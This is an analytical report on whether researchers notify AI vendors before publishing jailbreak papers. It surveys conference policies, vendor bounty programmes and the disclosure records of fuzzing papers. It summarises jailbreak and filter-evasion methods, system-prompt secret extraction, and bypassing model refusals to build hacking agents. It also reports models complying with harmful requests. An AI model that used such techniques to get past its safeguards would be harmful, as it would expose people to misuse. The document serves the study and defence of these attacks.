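An ethics committee that examines a jailbreak paper is likely to ask whether the vendor knows about the attack. The international standard ISO 29147 covers coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the vendor before the public. As Lent and colleagues describe it, the researcher makes a best effort to reach the vendor, the two often agree on a timetable, and whoever announces the flaw also explains how people can protect themselves. The practice comes from software. All four security conferences have some version of it, but none says in its current call for papers whether it covers jailbreaks.

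### What each conference expects

USENIX has the strictest rule. In its 2026 guidelines, it expects researchers to disclose vulnerabilities "as soon as they are discovered". Publishing a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it exposes people to attack, and so does keeping quiet, because someone else may find the same flaw. Authors have to state whom they told and what happened. If they have told nobody by the time they submit, reviewers may reject the paper unless the authors convincingly argue that a delay is better for users or the public.

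That test rules out the most likely reason for jailbreak researchers to delay. If they tell the vendor early, the vendor may block the attack halfway through the experiments, and the remaining tests would then measure a different system. Waiting for this reason makes scientific sense, but it doesn't help users. Researchers can reduce the problem by running the main tests within a few days, or on a dated snapshot if the vendor offers one. It is also hard to say when a fuzzer has "discovered" something, since it may find a working prompt within minutes and then run for weeks. The natural time to notify the vendor is probably when the researchers know that the search works reliably.

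For 2027, USENIX only encourages authors to consult these guidelines, and its call sets no deadline for telling a vendor. ACM CCS followed the USENIX policy for 2026, so the stricter rule also applied there.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the clearest deadline. For 2027, it strongly recommends that authors tell the vendor about a vulnerability before they submit, and requires them to do so by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions. The chairs allow a longer delay only in exceptional cases. The symposium has no conditional acceptance, so reviewers can't accept a paper on the promise that the vendor will be told later, and they may reject it if the authors haven't yet told the vendor. The rule covers software bugs, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot probably qualifies, but this definition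 of vulnerability is circular and doesn't settle the question.

The NDSS Symposium is more lenient. If a paper for 2027 describes a "potentially high-impact vulnerability", its authors should report the vulnerability or at least discuss their plan for doing so. The organisers don't define high impact, so authors can decide that their jailbreak is minor.

None of the four conferences sets a minimum time between notifying the vendor and publication. In the first USENIX cycle for 2026, authors who notified the vendor on the day they submitted gave it at least 142 days before the final-paper deadline, after which USENIX posted papers. An embargo until the symposium opened would have extended that to 351 days. Both periods are longer than the 90 days that software researchers often allow. But authors could also have posted a preprint the day after notifying the vendor without breaking any conference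 rule.

The machine-learning and language-processing checklists are a weak equivalent of a disclosure requirement. Neither the 2025 NeurIPS checklist nor the ACL Rolling Review checklist has a question about notifying the vendor, though an author could mention having done so when answering the questions about possible harms.

### The argument for giving notice first

Applied to jailbreaks, the case for disclosure has three premises and a conclusion:

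1. A jailbreak is a flaw in a system that people are using.
2. If researchers tell the vendor privately, the vendor can fix the flaw.
3. Fixing the flaw protects people.
4. Therefore, researchers must tell the vendor before they publish.

A duty to report a jailbreak usually includes a duty to wait before publishing as well as a duty to tell the vendor. Telling the vendor takes only an email, but the wait can last months, during which a rival group may publish the same idea. An objection to the duty to wait can therefore succeed without removing the duty to tell the vendor.

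### Is a jailbreak a flaw?

If a vendor trains a model to refuse requests for malware, a jailbreak that gets the model to write it exposes a flaw in the everyday sense. Security engineers usually reserve the word "vulnerability" for flaws that give an attacker data, access or control belonging to someone else, which most jailbreaks don't. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". Those features may have to stay available, with protections against large-scale misuse.

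Most vendors that have taken a position on jailbreaks exclude them from their programmes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handled reports of flaws up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues published the study at USENIX Security 2026. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched company websites and bounty platforms for reporting policies. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. For those 48, they counted which kinds of flaw each company accepted or excluded:

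| Type of flaw | Companies accepting it | Companies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept a flaw as a vulnerability when someone other than the attacker loses something. Prompt injection and jailbreaking can use very similar text, but an attacker may use prompt injection to steal another customer's data. OpenAI (2026) made the same distinction in the public bounty for safety problems it launched in March. The bounty covers text that hijacks a victim's AI agent at least half the time, and excludes jailbreaks.

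The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five mentioned poor reproducibility and four considered the risk low. Only two said that a patch was impossible, although academics might think of this objection first.

The jailbreak figures come from only 11 companies, three of which accept jailbreak reports. The other 253 companies may accept these reports under general rules or ignore them. The study also counts every company equally, while jailbreak papers mostly describe attacks on models from a few large developers. Some of those developers have changed their programmes since August 2025.

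Piao and colleagues offer an analogy that helps the vendors' case. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive text. The comparison works well for a chatbot that writes a rude poem, but less well for one that gives the user dangerous information they didn't have.

A company may exclude jailbreaks from its bug bounty but still accept reports of them. Google left them out of the AI bounty it announced in October 2025 but encouraged researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Microsoft excludes "content-related issues" from its AI bounty but accepts reports of them through its researcher portal. Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI), use the term "safeguard bypass" instead. Their joint post, UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, considers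 how to adapt software disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they have proposed principles for bypass bounties and disclosure programmes.

This seems like the right approach for conferences too. The reasons USENIX gives for disclosure are about harm to people, so they apply to a dangerous jailbreak whether or not anyone calls it a vulnerability.

### Can the vendor fix it?

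A sceptic could object that there is nothing to patch, because no line of code causes a jailbreak and changing the model's behaviour may require retraining. Piao and colleagues quote similar points from OpenAI, which said that such problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly, and Google, which said that complete mitigation may be infeasible.

But a vendor can often stop an attack without changing the model. It can use examples of the attack to train a classifier, a separate model that screens messages. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, so both know the process well and have an interest in changing it.

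Government testing provides some evidence that private reports lead to fixes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and the resulting fixes included classifier training. However, AISI had versions of the models that don't refuse requests and could read the safety monitor's reasoning. An academic who sends an unexpected email can't count on the same attention. Software-like flaws may also be faster to fix. When an American government team reported two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

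Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic set those on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Suppose a vendor receives ten million harmless messages a day and tightens a filter to stop a new jailbreak. If the change wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, it will block 10,000 a day, so the vendor might reasonably leave a minor jailbreak unfixed.

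*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) provides some evidence on how long known jailbreaks keep working. It reports tests by 0DIN, which has a business interest in jailbreak reports. 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before testing was complete. These counts suggest that vendors can block many old jailbreaks, though they don't show whether private reports were responsible.

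In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them. This is possible, but a neglected inbox could explain one unanswered email just as easily.

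### Does a fix protect anyone?

Some jailbreaks aren't worth fixing. OpenAI's examples include those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Other misuse is much more serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, is one attempt to tell the two apart. It adds up scores on four questions:

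- **Capability gain:** how much further does the jailbreak take an attacker than existing tools?
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

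The scale is an early draft by a company with an interest in how people rate its models, and it covers only cyberattacks. Still, it would give authors and reviewers at NDSS a starting point for deciding what "high-impact" means. It also shows a gap in the fuzzing papers, which measure breadth well but usually not capability gain. Without that measurement, neither the authors nor the vendor can say how many people a fix would protect.

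Authors who are unsure whether a jailbreak is serious enough to report should probably still notify the vendor, because an unnecessary notice does the vendor much less harm than an unreported vulnerability might do to a victim.

### Public methods, open models and thousands of prompts

Warning a vendor may be useful even when the kind of attack is well known. Jailbreak fuzzing has been public since 2023, but a vendor may still not know which prompts get past its current filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique is also rated as more severe than a secret one, because attackers can find it more easily. If attackers already use the exact prompt, however, authors have little reason to delay their paper, since the delay would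 no longer protect anyone.

Open-weight models are a harder case because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, notes that reporting programmes now also have to deal with modified copies that no developer controls. A notice can still help the developer improve the next version or release a separate filter. Advance warning also gives companies that run the model as a service time to install that filter before the attack becomes public, but delaying publication does very little for everyone else.

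Vendors of other models may need a warning as well. If a researcher develops a jailbreak on an open model and it also works on ChatGPT, OpenAI should hear about it.

A fuzzer also creates a practical problem because it can produce thousands of prompts. Software testers can group crashes that come from the same faulty code and report each group once. There is no equally reliable way to tell whether 1,000 jailbreaks exploit one weakness or 50. Vendors will also tolerate only so many automated reports. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

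It makes sense for researchers to report the search method once, with a representative sample of prompts, the model version and the success rate of each prompt. The success rate matters because a vendor may dismiss an attack that it can't reproduce. If a prompt works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). If it works 5% of the time, the chance is 23%, and the engineer would need 59 tries for a 95% chance.

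For hosted models, none of these objections is a good reason to keep a jailbreak from the vendor. They better support a limit on how long authors must wait to publish. A complete fix may never arrive, so requiring authors to wait for one could prevent a paper from ever being published. A fixed period, perhaps the 90 days common in software disclosure, would give the vendor time to update its filters and the authors a date when they can publish.

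### Where to report a jailbreak in 2026

Researchers who want to give notice may have trouble finding the right place. The main routes in 2026 were:

| Vendor | Bounty that includes jailbreaks | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private campaigns on certain harms, such as biological risks | Case-by-case rewards for some flaws with a clear fix |
| Anthropic | Restricted programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
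| Google | None | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products |
| Microsoft | None for content-related issues | Researcher portal, under "AI derived harm" |
| SpaceXAI | None | A safety email address |

Meta also restricts its bounty to privacy and security issues such as the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Piao and colleagues classify the Chinese developer Huawei as "silent" because its policy did not address AI flaws as of August 2025. A researcher could still send Huawei a report but would not know from the policy whether the company wanted it.

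In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the restricted programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. An academic who reports an attack this way might satisfy the conference's disclosure rule but lose the right to publish the paper. It is also unclear whether someone who signs may warn another vendor whose model has the same weakness.

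Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks fits academic work much better. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. Anthropic launched it after a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension within days of its release in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reasonably suspect that pressure from the suspension explains why the programme is more open than the one for chemical and biological weapons, where a leaked jailbreak could do at least as much damage.

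Google's reporting route is poorly suited to a fuzzer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its feedback buttons, which let them flag a particular reply but not describe a method. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report.

Testing for jailbreaks also carries some legal risk. It may break a vendor's terms of use, and a vendor's promise not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover a flaw that its bug bounty excludes. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that don't. They did not assess whether the promises cover jailbreaks.

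If an attack works on several models, working through a neutral coordinator would be more practical than negotiating with each company separately. The 2026 USENIX guidelines suggest a coordinator for widespread flaws and mention CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The CERT Coordination Center has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, with a common severity scale and a limited embargo. In July 2026, a group of American researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT center. The tool is at an early stage and depends on vendors being willing to take part.

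### China's 2021 rules

Researchers in China may also have legal duties when they find a flaw. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in effect since September 2021, require vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not release tools designed to exploit a flaw, give unpublished details of it to foreign organisations other than the vendor, or publish it before the vendor has a fix.

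The government wrote these rules for hardware and software before ChatGPT existed, and it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. If they do, a Chinese group could still warn OpenAI, because the restriction on sharing details abroad exempts the vendor. Publishing a paper would be harder, because the group might have to wait for a fix that never fully works, and releasing a fuzzer as an artifact could break the rule on exploit tools. Even submitting the paper to an American conference could be a problem, because foreign reviewers would see the attack before the public does.

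## What jailbreak authors told vendors before publishing

Researchers usually disclose a jailbreak to the vendor by email, so the public learns of the disclosure only if the researchers or the vendor mention it later. Most jailbreak papers describe it in a sentence or two in the ethics section, and readers have to take the researchers' word for it.

### The record for the main fuzzers

| Paper and first preprint | Whom the researchers told | When | Vendor's answer | Fix |
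|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer*, September 2023 | Companies behind the commercial models tested | Before the results became public | Not stated | Not stated |
| *MASTERKEY*, July 2023 | Developers of the chatbots tested | "Promptly" after successful attacks | Joint work on defences, according to the researchers | Not stated |
| *PAPILLON*, September 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
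| *TurboFuzzLLM*, February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In the GPTFuzzer preprint, Yu and colleagues say they contacted vendors before posting it, but they don't name the companies or say how much notice they gave. The closed models they tested belonged to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice, but readers can't tell whether any vendor got that much.

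The statement covers only closed models. The preprint also reports high success rates against open models such as Vicuna, Baichuan and Llama 2, but the researchers don't say whether they told the developers of those models. Every extra model in a transfer experiment can add another organisation to contact. Lent and colleagues point out that contacting each one personally doesn't scale as easily as running the experiments.

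The version that USENIX Security published in 2024 covers newer models, including Google's Gemini, but its disclosure sentence is almost unchanged. The method had been public for months by then, so Google could have had advance warning of the results on Gemini but not of the attack.

These two versions allow a rough test of whether conference review prompts disclosure. The preprint already contained the disclosure statement, next to results for models from 2023, so the USENIX reviewers probably didn't prompt it, although authors can revise a preprint after posting it. The group may also have written the statement with a security conference in mind. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the 2024 calls from USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE symposium all mentioned expectations about disclosure.

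In the preprint's ethics section, Yu and colleagues argue that their methods are straightforward, that earlier papers had hinted at them, and that the methods add little harm because jailbreaks written by people already work well. They dropped all three points from the conference version, perhaps because reviewers objected or because they needed the space.

Deng and colleagues describe more contact with vendors. They report sending their findings and recommendations to the developers of the chatbots they had evaluated, and "actively collaborating" with them on tests and defences. This is the only sign of a vendor's reaction in the table, and it comes from the researchers. They believed they were the first to jailbreak Bard and Bing Chat, and their timing tests suggested keyword checks, which a vendor can change without retraining the model. A fix was therefore plausible, but the paper doesn't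 record one.

Deng and colleagues withheld their full set of jailbreaks until the vendors had "properly addressed" the problem, but they didn't say how anyone could tell when that had happened. It is also unclear when the vendors learned of the jailbreaks. The preprint appeared in July 2023 under the title *Jailbreaker*, and the researchers later revised it, so the current text doesn't establish that the vendors knew at that time. That date matters more than the NDSS presentation in February 2024 because, by September 2023, Yu and colleagues had already used material from the preprint to build a version of the attack for comparison with their own.

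In *PAPILLON*, Gong and colleagues list model developers first among the people their work affects. They released the core of the fuzzer but withheld the prompts that had worked, and they acknowledge that someone could adapt the program to produce harmful images. It is unclear whether they contacted any vendor. Withholding prompts is not a substitute for contacting vendors, because a vendor can't train against prompts that researchers neither publish nor send to it.

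The ethics statement in *TurboFuzzLLM*, a paper from Amazon's cloud business, closely resembles the one in the GPTFuzzer preprint. Both include the same argument that the methods are straightforward and already documented, the same content warning, and a similar promise to give jailbreak templates only to verified researchers. Yu and colleagues, who wrote the GPTFuzzer preprint, also listed consulting their ethics board and notifying vendors. It is unclear whether the Amazon researchers also notified vendors.

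Even a careful author would find the last column of the table hard to fill in. After an update to GPT-3.5 stopped one jailbreak, Yu and colleagues got it working again by adding some text. OpenAI could truthfully have recorded the original prompt as fixed, even though the longer version worked.

### Four preprints from 2026

Some recent statements are much more specific. In one preprint from June 2026, the researchers report that they wrote to the safety teams at OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January, before submitting the paper, and sent each a technical report. The preprint came out more than four months later. The researchers don't say how the vendors responded, only that the process was still under way when they submitted the paper.

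The same researchers follow the open-science policy of ACM CCS, whose 2026 disclosure rule may well explain why their statement includes names and a date, while *LLM-Fuzzer* gives neither. They also shared more of their material, releasing a library of jailbreak templates that they described as desensitised, with a placeholder where each harmful request would go. The placeholders offer the public limited protection, because the template gets past the safeguards and anyone can supply a request. Still, coordinated disclosure usually allows researchers who warn the vendor early to publish more later.

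*OTTER* (2026) presents a system for rewriting jailbreaks so that they look less toxic to filters. The researchers say they notified OpenAI through its official security channel before submission, but give no date. They argue that the weakness is architectural and that there is no specific bug to repair, because filters and the model's own refusals react to the same surface features of a text. Many vendors would reject a report on these grounds, but the researchers sent one anyway and used the same argument to justify publishing.

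Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, told none of the three vendors whose models were tested about the jailbreaks reported in *ADVERSA*, reasoning that the successful ways of disguising harmful requests were widely known and that the experiment had revealed no novel technical vulnerability. The experiment consisted of 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful requests and three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Another language model, trained for the purpose, played the attacker and had up to ten rounds to succeed. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

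This is a weak reason, because the result was new even though the kind of attack was known. Anthropic may not have known that Claude Opus 4.6 would, in the first round, write a script for flooding a network with traffic. All three judges gave that reply the highest possible score for compliance. Thin evidence would have been a better reason. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that one conversation per combination is too few to show how reliably any of the four jailbreaks works.

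*ADVERSA* also shows how loosely researchers now use disclosure terms. Owiredu-Ashley's "responsible disclosure policy" meant withholding the attack prompts from the public, without warning the vendor. Researchers can ask for the prompts, and presumably so could a vendor that found the paper. However, the released software includes the attacker model, which can write new prompts.

*Moral Combat* (2026), an October preprint on disguising harmful requests as moral ones, relies on publication itself to reach developers. It argues that transparency raises awareness and motivates them to build better safeguards. That may be true in the long run, but this approach gives the vendor no head start over other readers.

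### Eighty language-processing papers

Lent and colleagues conducted the widest survey on the language-processing side. In each of the 80 papers, they read the sections where a disclosure would normally appear, then searched the rest for words such as "contact" and "company". They found no clear declaration of a coordinated disclosure. Forty-one papers had no discussion of ethics, and 36% had no usable code, counting broken links and empty repositories. Misuse was the harm raised most often. In 37% of papers, the authors recognised that criminals might use the work, but none reported warning a vendor.

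When a paper doesn't mention notifying vendors, its authors may still have done so, but the omission suggests that neither they nor the reviewers thought readers would expect it.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues counted similar things in their study of everything the four security conferences published in 2024:

| | Security conferences | Language-processing venues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,154 | 80 |
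| Years | 2024 | 2019–2024 |
| Selection | Every paper | Attacks on language models, and defences |
| Disclosure | 257 mention it (22%) | None declares it |
| Discussion of ethics | 315 (27%) | 39 (49%) |

Security researchers mentioned disclosure far more often than language-processing researchers, but discussed ethics less often. The gap in ethics discussion widens if we exclude security papers on human subjects, which language-model attacks seldom involve. Researchers discussed ethics in 102 of those 116 papers and in 213 of the other 1,038 security papers (21%).

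Luck can't explain the gap in disclosure. If language-processing papers had the same 22% disclosure rate, the chance of finding no disclosures among 80 papers would be less than one in 100 million (0.78⁸⁰). But the two studies differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

One problem with comparing the two groups of papers is when they were published. All the security papers are from 2024, but three-quarters of the language-processing papers are from 2023 or earlier. Some are from well before ChatGPT, when few people outside research used language models.

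The two samples also cover different subjects. The security sample includes flaws in all kinds of products, many made by companies that have received such reports for decades. It also includes proofs and system designs with nothing to disclose, which lowers the rate. The language-processing sample includes papers on defences, which likewise have nothing to disclose. The counts are not quite equivalent either, because a mention of disclosing vulnerabilities was enough for the security papers, while Lent and colleagues looked for a clear declaration that the authors had gone through the process.

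The most serious problem is the choice of targets. In most of the language-processing papers, researchers attacked or defended models they ran themselves, such as BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that anyone can download. Some groups had trained the target themselves, so there was no vendor to warn. Lent and colleagues argue that Google and Meta, which still distribute BERT and RoBERTa, should hear about flaws in them. This is reasonable, but few security researchers would consider it a serious lapse not to report a flaw in an ageing free model.

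How much we can learn from the zero therefore depends on how many of the 80 papers attacked a hosted product. If authors who attack one disclose half the time, we would find no disclosures 25% of the time with two such papers, but only 0.4% of the time with eight. We can't get that number from Lent and colleagues' chart of targets, because it groups GPT-2, which anyone can download, with GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI hosts, under a single GPT label. They do report that even the papers on newer proprietary models did not state clearly whether a disclosure took place. Those few papers are better evidence of a real difference than the other 70-odd.

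Authors in both communities seem to have written about what their conferences asked for, which may explain the higher rate of ethics discussion in language-processing papers. Language-processing authors fill in a checklist that covers risks and annotators but has no question about vendors. Three of the four security conferences mentioned disclosure in their 2024 calls for papers but didn't require a general discussion of ethics.

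### Disclosure at machine-learning venues

Researchers who published outside the four security conferences have also warned vendors. The best-known early example is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Zou, Wang and colleagues posted in July 2023. They used open models to find strings of text that made a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots. Before publishing, they told the companies whose hosted models they had attacked. Lent and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the preprints they excluded, so their sample omits a prominent disclosure.

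The GPTFuzzer preprint appeared about two months later. Its argument for full publication closely follows Zou and colleagues' argument, and it reports the notice to vendors in similar words. A software-security group may therefore have taken its disclosure statement from a machine-learning paper, whereas we would expect the reverse if the norm had spread from the security conferences.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (ICML 2024), describes how to recover some of a hosted model's internal numbers by querying it. According to Lent and colleagues, the researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. None of the fuzzing papers describes disclosure as fully. But this attack takes something valuable from the vendor rather than jailbreaking the model, and vendors accept reports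 of model extraction much more readily than reports of jailbreaks.

Anthropic announced its work on many-shot jailbreaking, which depends on very long prompts, in April 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. Before publishing, it told other developers about the jailbreak and added defences to its own systems. As a vendor, Anthropic could make its own fix and probably knew whom to contact at rival companies, advantages that a university group lacks.

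### When the jailbreak is only a tool

Researchers also jailbreak models to study something else. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, mostly for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weak points. Thirty-five of the papers came from a search of a publication database, and the other 19 were preprints that cite two early papers in the field.

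A hacking agent is useless if its model refuses to help with hacking. Nine papers (17%) describe deliberately getting round such refusals, and none of them reports telling the model's provider. In three more papers, the researchers chose a model for its weaker safeguards.

With only nine papers, we can't conclude that such researchers never tell providers. Even if 28% of them did, we would find none in nine papers about 5% of the time. But the audit's other results make it unlikely that these researchers simply didn't know about disclosure. The only paper in the audit that found a new vulnerability in ordinary software reported it to the vendor. In three others, the researchers contacted a model provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed, so they knew where to write. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers treat a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth reporting.

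Some of these bypasses may be so well known that the provider would learn nothing new from another report. But the wider pattern is similar. In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that others could misuse their agent, and in 15% they offered a concrete countermeasure. In 91%, they described precautions to stop the agent from damaging its immediate targets or their own laboratory.

About 23% of the peer-reviewed papers from the database either bypassed a model's safeguards or chose a less restricted model, compared with 21% of the preprints. Lent and colleagues feared that ethical practice would be substantially worse outside reputable venues, but the preprints in this audit discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often as the database papers. The samples are too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant.

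### Does the venue or the authors' background predict disclosure?

The best evidence that the venue matters comes from within the security community. Many of the same people submit to all four conferences, so authors' backgrounds vary less than the conferences' rules. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that ACM CCS gave authors only minimal guidance on ethics in 2024. It also had the lowest share of papers with ethics vocabulary in a separate count by Hantke and colleagues. This fits the idea that authors respond to the instructions in a call for papers. But the conferences also publish different mixes of topics, and the count covered ethics vocabulary in general, so it may not apply to disclosure.

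The machine-learning counterexamples support the authors' background as the explanation for disclosure. Nicholas Carlini is an author of both the suffix paper and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and had earlier led work on extracting training data from language models that appeared at USENIX Security. Researchers with this background seem to keep the custom of disclosure when they publish at ICML. The two papers are not really independent examples, though, because they share an author. All three counterexamples are in this comparison because their authors disclosed, so they can show that disclosure happens at machine-learning venues but not how often.

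For jailbreaks of hosted models, the researchers' background looks like a slightly better predictor of advance disclosure than the publication venue. *LLM-Fuzzer* and *MASTERKEY* can't separate the two, since security researchers wrote both papers and published them at security conferences. *ADVERSA* doesn't help much either, because Owiredu-Ashley had no conference rule to follow and no institution to ask for advice.

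Two papers suggest that whether researchers tell vendors about a jailbreak may depend more on its role in the work than on who the researchers are or where they publish. Gelei Deng is the first author of both *MASTERKEY* and *PentestGPT*, several colleagues worked on both, and both appeared at leading security conferences. The jailbreaks were the main result of *MASTERKEY*, and the researchers told the vendors about them. *PentestGPT*, which USENIX Security published in 2024, presents an agent for penetration testing, and jailbreaking was only a means to that end. Happe and Cito trace the practice of wording prompts so that a model won't refuse back to two early papers, *PentestGPT* and one of their own, and they found no report of a bypass to a provider in any of the papers they audited.

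If this is typical, a rule that applies to authors who "find a vulnerability" will miss many jailbreaks, because the authors don't think they have found one. A conference could instead ask everyone whose experiments got past a model's safeguards whether the vendor knows how they did it.

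## Whether security review made the attacks more rigorous

Reviewers usually have to trust authors who say they warned a vendor, but they can examine the experiments for themselves. In a rigorous jailbreak paper, the success rate means what readers will take it to mean. Six practices make that more likely:

- **Identified models.** The authors name the snapshot they attacked (one dated version of a model), rather than just "GPT-4".
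- **Fair baselines.** Rival attacks get the same requests, the same judge and the same number of queries.
- **Validated judges.** Someone has compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, on the kind of replies the experiment produces.
- **Repeated runs.** The authors run a random search several times and report how much the results vary.
- **Adapted defences.** The authors test the attack on a defender who knows about it and has responded.
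- **Modest claims.** The conclusions cover the models tested and no others.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 for problems of this kind. The papers came from the four security conferences and four leading software-engineering conferences, and each either tested the security of language models or used the models for security work. Two members of a 15-person team independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their disagreements. Agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have reached somewhat different counts.

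Every paper had at least one pitfall. The authors of the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the team found. Four of the nine are especially relevant to jailbreak research:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least in part | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model | 62 | 0 |
| Conclusions that go beyond the models tested | 34 | 5 |
| One fixed or inadequate prompt for every model | 23 | 5 |
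| Labels from a language model that nobody validated | 15 | 9 |

Fifty-three of the papers (73.6%) gave insufficient model details throughout, and nine more did so in part. Overgeneralising affected 47.2% of papers at least in part, but only 14 (19.4%) throughout.

The sample includes *LLM-Fuzzer*, *MASTERKEY* and *Do Anything Now*, but Evertz and colleagues deliberately avoid linking pitfalls to individual papers. They report that papers on "fuzzing", which use language models to fuzz ordinary software, had the fewest pitfalls, with an average of 1.4 out of nine. Despite its name, *LLM-Fuzzer* is in a different category, on the security of language models, where the average was about 1.8.

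These results show that security reviewers accepted many papers with poorly identified models. They don't show that reviewers elsewhere would have done better, because the study has no comparison group from machine-learning venues. It also doesn't include rejected papers or early drafts, so it can't show how many problems the reviewers caught. All 72 papers predate the USENIX rule that authors submit their artifacts with the paper. Code often contains the exact name of the model it queries, so that rule may have reduced the most common problem as a side effect.

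### One name, two success rates

To find out how much a missing version number matters, Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on several snapshots of OpenAI's models. They put a secret key in each model's hidden instructions and told the model to keep it confidential. Then they made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, divided evenly among 16 types of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the reply, so scoring didn't rely on a judge that could make mistakes. The experiment tests whether a model keeps a secret rather than whether it refuses a harmful request.

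The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the January 2024 snapshot. We can check whether chance explains the gap by supposing that both snapshots were equally vulnerable:

- The best estimate of their shared success rate is the average, 10.37%.
- The standard error of the difference between two samples of 1,000 is √(2 × 0.1037 × 0.8963 / 1,000), or 1.36 percentage points.
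- The observed gap is 11.48 points, or 8.4 standard errors.

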